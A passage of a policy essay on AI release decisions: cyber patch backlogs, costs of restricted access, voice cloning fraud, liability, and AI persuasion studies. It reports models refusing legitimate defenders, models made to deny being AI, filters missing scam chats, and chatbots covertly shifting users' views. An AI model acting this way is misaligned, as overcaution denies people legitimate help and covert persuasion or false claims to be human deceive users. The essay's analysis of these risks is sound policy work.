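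Anthropic and OpenAI both justify restricted access partly on the grounds that it gives defenders time. Defenders get the model first and use it to find and fix flaws in their software, so there is less left to attack by the time everyone else has an equally able model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Glasswing a differential access programme, in which some people get a capability before others. The argument works only if defenders find the dangerous flaws, repair them, and get the repairs onto the machines people use before attackers have a comparable model.

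Defenders are finding flaws much faster than they are repairing them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* covered a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger as fixed, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. If the 217 repairs took the seven months since April, the pace was 31 a month. Fixing the other 4,866 in six months would require about 810 a month, or 26 times that pace.

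| Repairs a month | Backlog cleared in 2 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 200 | 8% | 25% | 49% |
| 810 | 33% | 100% | – |

The table assumes no new reports. If reports also arrived evenly over those seven months, about 730 came in each month, so maintainers would have to work at nearly the highest pace in the table just to keep the backlog from growing.

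The ledger probably understates what defenders have achieved, because maintainers may fix a flaw without telling Anthropic and large companies repair their own products. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Two British government pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix over 1,000 flaws in public systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Money and staff evidently make a great difference, so a head start of a few months may be long enough for Microsoft but far too short for a volunteer who maintains a widely used program in the evenings.

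Defenders might not need to fix every flaw. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that this share stayed steady in 2026 even though the number of recorded flaws more than doubled (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). If the same share applied to the ledger's backlog, attackers would exploit only about 68 of the 4,866 flaws, and maintainers could repair those in a little over two months at their present pace.

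This is the best reply to the repair figures, but it depends on knowing which 68 flaws to fix. Severity ratings help, and Mythos Preview seems to be good at making them, but nobody can be sure which flaws attackers will choose. The 1.4% also partly reflects the skilled work needed to write an exploit, and Epoch AI found the biggest jump in exploit writing. If exploits became easier to write and the share rose to 5%, attackers would use 243 of the flaws, and repairing those would take about eight months even if defenders knew in advance which ones to fix. The share has also held steady while the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number attackers exploit has roughly doubled too, to about 1,400 out of 100,000.

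A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. The NCSC reviewed 337 incidents for its 2026 annual report and found that most successful attacks still used familiar weaknesses. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, even intruders with links to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had a patch. Publishing a patch can temporarily increase the risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A model that is good at developing exploits shortens the time this takes. Haigh now advises organisations to install patches within hours rather than days, which few small clinics can do.

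How long the head start lasts depends on how quickly other developers catch up. In October, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months. Haigh cited a lag of four to six months. AISI had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A lag of six or seven months from April gave defenders with Mythos Preview until October or November. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra gives March or April 2027.

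These dates are rough, and AISI warned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat a jump like Mythos Preview's. The lead may also differ by ability. GLM-5.3 came closer to the best closed models at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

A short head start is still useful. Attackers can't use a flaw that defenders fix in six months against people who install the repair, and the partners' software runs on a very large number of machines. But the figures don't support the idea that defenders can finish the repairs before a model is released. Anthropic would have had to wait years for that, and it launched Fable 5 on the strength of its safeguards instead. That is defensible for a hosted model, since the safeguards continue to hinder attackers while maintainers work through the backlog. A developer that plans to publish weights can't rely on safeguards in the same way,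 so the pace of repair matters far more for open weights.

An AI developer could make the delay more useful by spending on repairing flaws as well as on finding them. Anthropic donated $4 million, compared with the $100 million in free computing time it offered. The NCSC doubts that manual repair can ever keep up with discovery at this speed and wants software developers to prevent whole classes of flaw from the start, which will take longer than any head start AI developers now offer.

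### What restriction costs defenders

Restrictions burden honest users every day, even if no attacker ever appears. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately wanted. Its monitors may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, AI models refused requests for help from legitimate defenders. Someone investigating a break-in has to work out what the attacker's code did, but a classifier may detect only that the request involves attack code. A refusal during such an investigation is more harmful than one during a routine check, because the intruder may still be inside.

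Suppose 95 of every 100 requests for advanced security work come from defenders and five from attackers. A model that responds to 2% of such requests, as the Daybreak Blue version did, would turn away 93 defenders to stop five attackers. That could still be the right choice if one successful attack did more damage than 93 delays. Some of the defenders could also apply for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The refusals are much harder to justify when an attacker can download a model that never refuses.

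Vetting also favours organisations that are already well protected. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly very large companies, which have their own security teams and could afford good tools anyway. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI, while those with old systems and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. Anthropic also let open-source maintainers apply for access, which matters because many other programs depend on their code. A developer that chooses partners by size will tend to miss the places where repairs would do the most good.

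### Withholding a finding

A developer can also release a model and withhold something it discovered. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and worked with it on what to disclose. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

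Withholding a finding usually does much less harm than withholding a model. A hospital loses a tool if it has no access to a model that finds flaws, but it loses almost nothing by not knowing how to break an old code, because it can protect itself by moving to the new standards. The two companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They could warn everybody without helping attackers much, although attackers do learn from the warning that there is something to find.

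The same approach wouldn't work for an ordinary software flaw that has no fix yet, because the maintainer needs the details to write one. Anthropic therefore gives the details to the maintainer first and the public later. With cryptography, no single maintainer can fix the problem for everyone. Thousands of organisations have to replace the cryptography they use, and deciding which systems to change first is harder because the companies haven't disclosed the details.

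Like open weights, a finding can't be taken back once it is published. But keeping it secret doesn't stop others from discovering it. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third could too. Secrecy also doesn't remove the models that produced the finding, so OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards against using them for new attacks on widely used cryptography.

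The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause would reduce the number of people who could leak a dangerous method, but the next weakness might then be discovered only through an attack, without the months of warning that organisations now have to replace their old codes.

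## Impersonating a person or passing as human

A thief who can imitate a finance director over the phone may not need a software flaw to get into the company's accounts. Impersonating a particular person wrongs that person as well as whoever is fooled, and a developer can ask people for consent before copying their voices. A model can also pass as human without copying anyone in particular, in which case there is nobody to ask for consent.

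### Copying a particular person

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs's commercial service, using two recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without telling them that some voices might be artificial, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said the speaker was the same about 80% of the time. They rarely made that mistake with two real people who sounded alike, so they were not just answering yes to everything.

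Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The listeners were strangers to the speakers, so none of this shows how well people would recognise a fake of someone they know. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested this for writing, using a system that imitated one of the researchers from ten years of that person's messages. The researcher's friends and colleagues chatted with two unseen partners and had to pick the real one. They chose the system over a friend doing an impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and with so few rounds only a very large effect would have been detectable. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite an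 earlier experiment in which imitated messages fooled strangers far more often than acquaintances.

The game's rules barred questions such as what one player had given another for a birthday, because they would have made the game too easy, but a suspicious relative can ask such questions.

People seem to do better with video. In *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), 80 people with a wide range of hearing abilities judged clips in person, and they were right 84% to 87% of the time when a clip contained an audiovisual fake. But accuracy varies widely with the material. Among the studies that *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews, the lowest accuracy was 16%, for recordings that mixed real and cloned speech.

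Learning to spot fakes helps people little if they also stop believing real recordings. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game, covering 138 speech systems. Players caught 71% of the fakes, about the same as in a similar game in 2021, but accepted only 64% of the genuine recordings, down from 73%. They conclude that people have become more suspicious. Some of the drop may be due to the choice of recordings, since many of the genuine ones came from collections that didn't exist in 2021.

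At those rates, someone who received 1,000 genuine calls and one cloned one would suspect 359 genuine callers and still have a 29% chance of trusting the clone. Software did much better in the same game, at 94.5%, but detectors often fail on speech from systems that were not in their training data.

### Passing as some human or other

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is the human. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran it with nearly 500 people. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that after five minutes, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it didn't. Bergen suspected that models could appear human but couldn't work out how to do it on their own. Models also passed in a version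 with 15-minute conversations.

That limit may no longer hold. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players got, and had it write its own instructions. They ran the test in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for the model because models learn from much less Finnish text. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out some skill among the judges, since a true success rate anywhere from about 32% to 63% would fit the result. Judges who relied on slang and spelling mistakes as signs of a human did worst, while those who asked about personal memories and tastes, or probed for known weaknesses of AI, did somewhat better.

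Live speech has been harder to fake. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded conversations between volunteers and nine voice systems, and asked 397 people whether the second speaker was human. Depending on the system, they said yes for 7% to 31% of the conversations, compared with 87% when the second speaker was a human speaking English and 70% when it was a human speaking Chinese. The systems understood what people said to them, but their rhythm and emotion sounded wrong. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

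A scammer can avoid the difficulty by playing a recording. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of scam calls, half in generic AI voices and half read by humans. The listeners correctly identified a voice as AI or human only 37.5% of the time. The study used only two AI voices and two human readers, so the result could easily reflect the particular voices chosen.

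Unlike most targets of fraud, most of these judges knew that one of the speakers might be a machine. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends somebody over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. They had 22 people chat for a week with two partners and told them that both partners were human, though one was an AI agent. When asked to do something, 46% of participants complied with the agent and 18% with the human. The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations and found that language models were already widely used there. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by text message.

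A scammer doing this has no need to copy anyone. The same goes for someone running fake personas in a political campaign.

### Fraud figures and AI's share

In 2025, the latest full year with official figures, the FTC, the American consumer regulator, received more than a million reports of imposter scams, with losses of $3.5 billion, up nearly 20% (FTC, 2026). Most of the reports involved no loss (Agostino, 2026, *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year*). Victims lost $1 billion to people posing as businesses, often banks, and $920 million to people posing as the government.

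The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 32,424 complaints to the bureau about government impersonators in 2025, up from 17,367 in 2024. Losses roughly doubled to $798 million. These figures can't be added to the FTC's because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

The FBI also gave AI its own section for the first time. It counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Those losses are about 4% of the $20.9 billion total that SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives for all internet crime reported to the bureau.

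| Type of fraud, 2025 | Total reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails and payment requests | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

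The best-known use of voice cloning, a fake call from a relative in trouble, accounts for only a little over $5 million.

The true share could be much higher or lower than 4%. The FBI thinks many victims never realise that a scammer used AI. If victims noticed it in only one case out of five, AI would have played a part in about 21% of all losses. But a complaint that mentions AI doesn't show that the scam needed AI to succeed, since scammers were taking billions of dollars before they had it. Developers therefore can't use these figures to estimate how much risk a new voice model would add. The figures also don't separate cloned voices from chatbots that write messages, so a developer of either can't tell how much of the losses involved its kind of product.

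### The systems developers held back in 2024

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company gave the system to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. One partner used it to restore the voice of a patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. OpenAI put off deciding whether to release the system more widely and urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities.

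In April, Microsoft researchers showed VASA-1, which turned one photograph and a sound clip into a video of a talking face. They had no plans to release it until they were certain that people would use it responsibly. In June they took the same position on VALL-E 2, a voice system whose speech they judged to be as good as a human's. They published a paper explaining each method but did not release either system.

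Eight months before OpenAI's announcement, *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) described cloned voices as easy to get through low-cost commercial services. In January 2024 a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice in phone calls telling tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote. A magician made the recording for $150 using ElevenLabs' service, which cost as little as $5 a month.

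Free tools followed quickly. The start-up MyShell released OpenVoice V2 in April 2024, Alibaba released CosyVoice in July, and Resemble AI released Chatterbox in 2025. Anyone can download these tools and copy a voice from a short sample. Müller, who also works for Resemble AI, and Choong found that listeners had the most difficulty detecting fake voices from commercial systems and models of Chatterbox's type. About two months after Microsoft showed VASA-1, which animates a portrait from a recording, a team led by Fudan University published Hallo, which does the same.

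Delaying Voice Engine therefore probably prevented very little fraud. It may have kept voice cloning from some casual ChatGPT users who would not have looked for a specialist tool, but nobody has measured this. The delay probably didn't hurt honest users much either, since most of them could use competitors' tools instead. OpenAI's warning to the banks may have been its most useful precaution, because a bank that stopped relying on voices to identify customers was safer from every cloning tool.

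### Two hundred thousand small frauds

A threshold of $1 billion of damage in a single incident excludes 200,000 separate frauds of $5,000 each, even though they cost the same in total. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, and it's possible that none of those frauds would count as a severe harm under that threshold.

One reason to treat a single disaster differently is that a loss of $1 billion might bring down a bank or close a hospital, whereas 200,000 households losing $5,000 each are unlikely to do either. But individual losses aren't always small. The average loss in FBI complaints that mention AI is about $40,000, and an FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* attributes part of the recent rise to losses of $100,000 or more.

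The total loss from many small harms is also much more certain than the loss from a possible catastrophe. Suppose fraudsters use a voice model to make 20 million calls a year, each with a 1% chance of taking $5,000. If the calls are independent, between 198,000 and 202,000 will almost certainly succeed, for a loss of about $1 billion. A developer that held back a model over a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack would be acting to prevent an average loss of $10 million a year. If it released the voice model without considering the fraud, it would be accepting a loss a hundred times as large.

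The main uncertainty is about the 1%. If the true figure is 2%, the loss doubles. But a developer can learn the true figure within months from the frauds that occur, which isn't possible with a disaster that may happen once in a century.

A threshold that counts only single incidents never requires a developer to estimate how much harm its model adds overall. The developer could fix this by adding a limit on total losses over a year. It would need to know which frauds involved its model, and victims can rarely say. A hosted service could keep records of the speech it generates and compare them with recordings that banks or the police send in. It would then have to estimate, roughly, how many of those frauds would have happened anyway with another tool. If nine-tenths of them would have, $1 billion in total losses would mean $100 million of marginal harm.

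### Precaution or ordinary liability

Counting these losses doesn't settle whether a developer should act before they happen. One could reasonably argue that the law should instead make whoever is responsible pay for them afterwards. A court can calculate how much money was stolen, and in principle a fraudster or a careless company can repay it. If developers had to pay for the fraud they made possible, they would add safeguards wherever these cost less than the losses they prevented, and regulators would not have to guess which safeguards were worthwhile. The patient who is losing their speech could also have the cloned voice without waiting for permission.

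Victims recover little. In 2025 an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money stopped $679 million, which was 58% of the amount at stake in the cases it took on but only about 3% of all losses reported to the bureau. Suing the company behind the voice model is harder, because the victim has to find out which model was used, and few people would pay a lawyer to do that over a $5,000 loss. After the New Hampshire calls, the authorities fined the consultant $6 million and a telephone company $1 million, but not the maker of the cloning tool. The FTC likewise brings cases against the impostors.

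A developer can have much less reason to prevent fraud when few victims can successfully sue it. Suppose a model enables 10,000 frauds that cost victims $5,000 each, or $50 million in total. Spending $3 million on consent checks would halve the number of frauds and save victims $25 million. If the developer had to pay for every fraud, it would buy the checks. If only one victim in 20 could successfully sue, the checks would save the developer just $1.25 million, and it would be cheaper to let the fraud continue.

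Some of the people harmed have nobody to sue. If Müller and Choong are right that people increasingly doubt genuine recordings, a daughter who calls her parents from a hospital may have trouble getting help because they suspect the call is fake.

The case for precaution seems stronger to me than liability's supporters allow, but only for cheap precautions.

These arguments justify asking for safeguards in advance where the safeguards cost far less than the fraud they prevent. Developers that leave them out can then be held liable. None of the arguments comes close to justifying withholding voice cloning altogether, because the losses are mostly financial and equivalent tools are already on sale.

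### What each remedy stops

| Measure | What it can stop | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent check | Cloning from recordings found online | Downloaded models | Delay for honest users |
| Voice blocklist | Imitation of well-known people | Imitation of everyone else | Refusals for people who sound similar |
| Watermark | Nothing directly, but it helps others trace a fake | Tools that add no mark | Distrust of unmarked recordings |
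| Disclosure of AI | Businesses passing off chatbots as staff | Anyone willing to break the rule | Very little |
| Call-back | Most urgent requests in a borrowed identity | Scammers with an invented identity | A few minutes' delay |

A consent check might ask the voice's owner to read aloud a randomly chosen sentence, which a fraudster with an old recording couldn't easily do. Patients who have already lost their speech couldn't do it either, so a developer would need another way to confirm their consent, perhaps through a speech clinic.

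In 2024, OpenAI suggested a blocklist to prevent the creation of voices too similar to those of prominent people. This might have stopped the fake Biden calls, but it wouldn't protect a grandmother from a caller imitating her grandson if he isn't famous. Extending the list to everybody would require collecting everybody's voice, which would create a new target for thieves.

Under EU rules that began to apply on 2 August, chatbots must tell users that they are not human, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A watermark helps only if somebody checks for it, and people don't usually run detection software during a phone call. Incomplete or falsified labels can also make people distrust authentic content more than they would with no labels at all,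 according to evidence from the US standards institute NIST cited in *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026).

Disclosure is the only measure in the table aimed specifically at machines passing as human. It takes little effort and would stop a company from presenting its chatbot as a member of staff. But Gressel and colleagues found that commercial models from all the major providers could be made to deny being AI, even when instructed to disclose it. The content filters they tested caught none of the romance-baiting conversations, because most of the messages are merely friendly and give filters little to detect.

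Calling back on a known number works however the fraudster faked the voice, whether with a downloaded model or by mimicking it themselves. The FTC advises people who get a suspicious demand to contact the organisation through a number or website they know is real. A family can do the same when a relative asks for money, and a bank can check with its customer before sending a large payment. Few calls involve a request for money, so calling back is far less trouble than judging every voice by ear.

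Calling back on a known number fails against romance-baiting, because the number the victim knows belongs to the scammer. A warning from a third party may work better. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each.

### Banning a use

The European Union has gone further with "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that regulators investigated the chatbot Grok after changes to its image-editing tools let users make such images, often of women and minors. Lawmakers then added nudification to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according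 to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

The EU ban on "nudification" targets a use, so general-purpose image models can stay on the market, but developers still have a duty under it. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems sold for making nudified images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent their creation. The same rules apply to child sexual abuse material.

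A ban on AI nudifiers makes sense because honest users lose almost nothing. No one needs these images the way a patient needs a cloned voice, and money can't undo the harm to someone whose pictures have spread. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament, expects minimal costs for most providers because they already block such images. A ban on all voice cloning would be much harder to defend, though a ban on cloning without consent could be justified in a similar way.

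Enforcement depends on national authorities, the European AI Office and the Commission working together. They will also have to decide what counts as a reasonable safety measure in an open-weight image model, when anyone who downloads the model can remove such measures.

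## Persuasion and the manipulation of public debate

The European Union could ban nudification because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to do it. A similar ban on persuasion would be absurd, since charities, doctors and election candidates all try to change people's minds. A developer therefore has to ask what else someone would need, besides a persuasive model, to do large-scale harm.

What someone needs to manipulate public opinion depends on the method. Someone who wants to argue with voters one at a time needs a great many of them to agree to a conversation. Someone who wants to steer people without their noticing needs control of a chatbot or writing tool they already use. A propagandist could also flood a debate with invented participants so that real ones misjudge what most people think, but the fakes would have to get past the platform's checks and attract real people's attention.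 Whatever the method, the changed opinions must last until people act on them.

### Arguing with one person at a time

Models are now better than skilled people at persuading others in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or a machine. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

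All the human persuaders except the ordinary online workers competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points by which AI moved it |
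|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, though the improvement could have been due to chance, and AI still led by about four points.

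The models lost their lead over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues held them to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The two were then equally persuasive. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while unrestricted models wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted models made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

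A developer could impose the same limits on a hosted service, but long, quick, detailed answers are much of what honest users want from a chatbot. The limits also wouldn't stop one model from holding thousands of conversations at once, which no human debater can do.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised an extra 7p per person and Claude Opus 4.6 raised an extra 21p. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when the cost is no more than £1.

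An earlier study by the same group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), looked at what makes one model more persuasive than another. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) summarises the results. More than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models, and their opinions moved by about 10 points on average. A conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion and instructions to include many facts each made more difference than size. Tailoring the arguments to a person's background and views added little.

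Extra training is important to persuasiveness, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so someone who wanted a more persuasive model might not need a newer one. The finding about tailoring is more reassuring, since it suggests that a propagandist would gain little from stolen personal data. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* cites research published in *Science* which found that the harder chatbots push to persuade, the less accurate their claims become.

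### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, people had agreed to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to it. They gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

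The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

The figure for the covert chatbot is an average over everybody in the group, and people don't often talk to chatbots about economic policy. An average shift of 1 point could mean that only one user in 20 raised the subject and that each of them moved by 20 points. A subject that people ask about constantly, such as their health, might therefore give a covert chatbot more chances to persuade. The estimate is also imprecise. If the groups were of similar size, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.034 standard deviations,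 and the true effect could be two or three times as large. Even then, it would be far smaller than the effect of one open conversation.

Writing tools may be a better way to steer people covertly, because they alter what everyone else reads. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes a test in which models from several companies turned people's texts into improved social media posts. The models consistently shifted the writer's position, for instance towards gun control and against the death penalty, even when told to keep the meaning. When the researchers recreated a feature of X that explains posts, the chatbot Grok was more supportive of posts opposing abortion than of posts defending abortion rights. They traced this to one instruction from the platform, to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

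The changes to the posts were measured, but the effect on public opinion comes from a simulation of how small biases might spread through social networks.

Covert steering is an unusual kind of misuse because the people best placed to do it run the chatbot or the platform. Restricting who can use a model doesn't stop a company from writing slanted instructions for its own product. An outsider could build a slanted chatbot from a model with open weights, but would then have to persuade millions of people to switch to it.

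### Reach times effect

The total effect on public opinion is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on them. If a covert chatbot moves opinion by 1 point among a tenth of an electorate, opinion across the whole electorate moves by 0.1 points.

One real figure for the reach of open persuasion comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent more than 3 million texts for campaigns that used AI to talk to voters, and that these led to more than 35,000 conversations. If every text went to a different person, about 1.2% of recipients talked to the AI. The electorate in the table has 10 million people.

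| Method | Share of electorate reached | Effect on those reached | Change across the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversations by text | 1.2% | 21 points | 0.25 points |
| The same conversations, ten months later | 1.2% | about 3 points | 0.04 points |
| Covert chatbot used by a tenth of voters | 10% | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| Covert chatbot used by half of voters | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |

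The first row is probably too high, because someone answering a campaign text on the bus is unlikely to spend 14 minutes on it. The second row assumes that the effect fades as it did for Hackenburg and colleagues, who surveyed 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

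The table also shows why a weak method can matter more than a strong one. A covert chatbot has to reach about a quarter of the electorate to match the texts. Most propagandists could not reach that many people, but a company with a popular product might.

Simon argues that getting people's attention is the hard part of persuasion, and the cost estimates support this. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes both getting people to receive a message and getting them to accept it. Simon reports its estimate that a chatbot costs between $48 and $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000. That saving is useful but hardly revolutionary, because the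 campaign still has to pay to reach people even though AI makes the argument itself nearly free.

### From opinions to votes

Even a large change of opinion may not change a vote. A voter who comes to like one candidate's tax policy may still vote for the other because of immigration or party loyalty, or may not vote at all. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which a model's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour, and conversations full of facts were less effective at getting people to take political action.

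Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which people talked to chatbots that supported a candidate in the American, Canadian or Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. About one in 25 American participants changed how they said they would vote, as did roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles. David Rand, a senior author on the studies, cautioned that voting intentions aren't the same as votes. About a third of the persuasive effect in the United States remained after a month.

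Suppose a campaign uses chatbots to talk to 120,000 people in an electorate of 10 million a month before election day, and one in 25 of them, or 4,800 people, switches sides. If a third of those keep their new choice and two-thirds of that group vote, the campaign gains about 1,070 votes. The opponent loses the same number, so the margin changes by about 2,100 votes, or 0.03 percentage points of the votes cast. An effect this small could decide a presidential election, since one was once decided by 537 votes in Florida. But the other side can use chatbots too, and a campaign can't know in advance that the result will be that close.

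All of this evidence concerns elections. A riot, a bank run or a vaccine boycott might need only a few thousand people to act within a day or two, before the effect of persuasion fades. The experiments provide very little evidence about those cases, because testing them would be unethical.

### Influence operations and their reach

If persuasive models were already changing politics, the American midterms would have been a likely place to see it. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that American intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others to influence voters, but that they appeared minimal overall. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, studied three groups of China-linked accounts that were active on X before the vote and found that most of the attention they got came from within their own circles.

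Legal campaigners spent far more. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly paid for by Republicans. Spending on them exceeded $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. One advertisement showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, and another showed Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that celebrated the September 11 attacks. Both men won, though they might have won by more without the advertisements. Many of the scenes were too absurd to believe and may have made voters feel manipulated.

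*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the experimental results have not carried over to the real world. Every campaign and intelligence agency can buy these models, so if they worked as well outside the laboratory, somebody should have noticed by now. AISI has also found little evidence that people are using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale, though it thinks this may change.

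A successful influence operation would be hard to notice. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by CNA, points out that some attempts come to light only much later, and that targets have an incentive to keep quiet. The match between the election results and the polls doesn't rule out a successful operation, because one that changed people's minds before the election would have changed the polls as well.

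The accounts Graphika found had access to good language models but failed because they had almost no audience, as one would expect from the calculation of reach. Hackenburg and colleagues note that covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations, so better evidence may come soon.

### Coordinated personas

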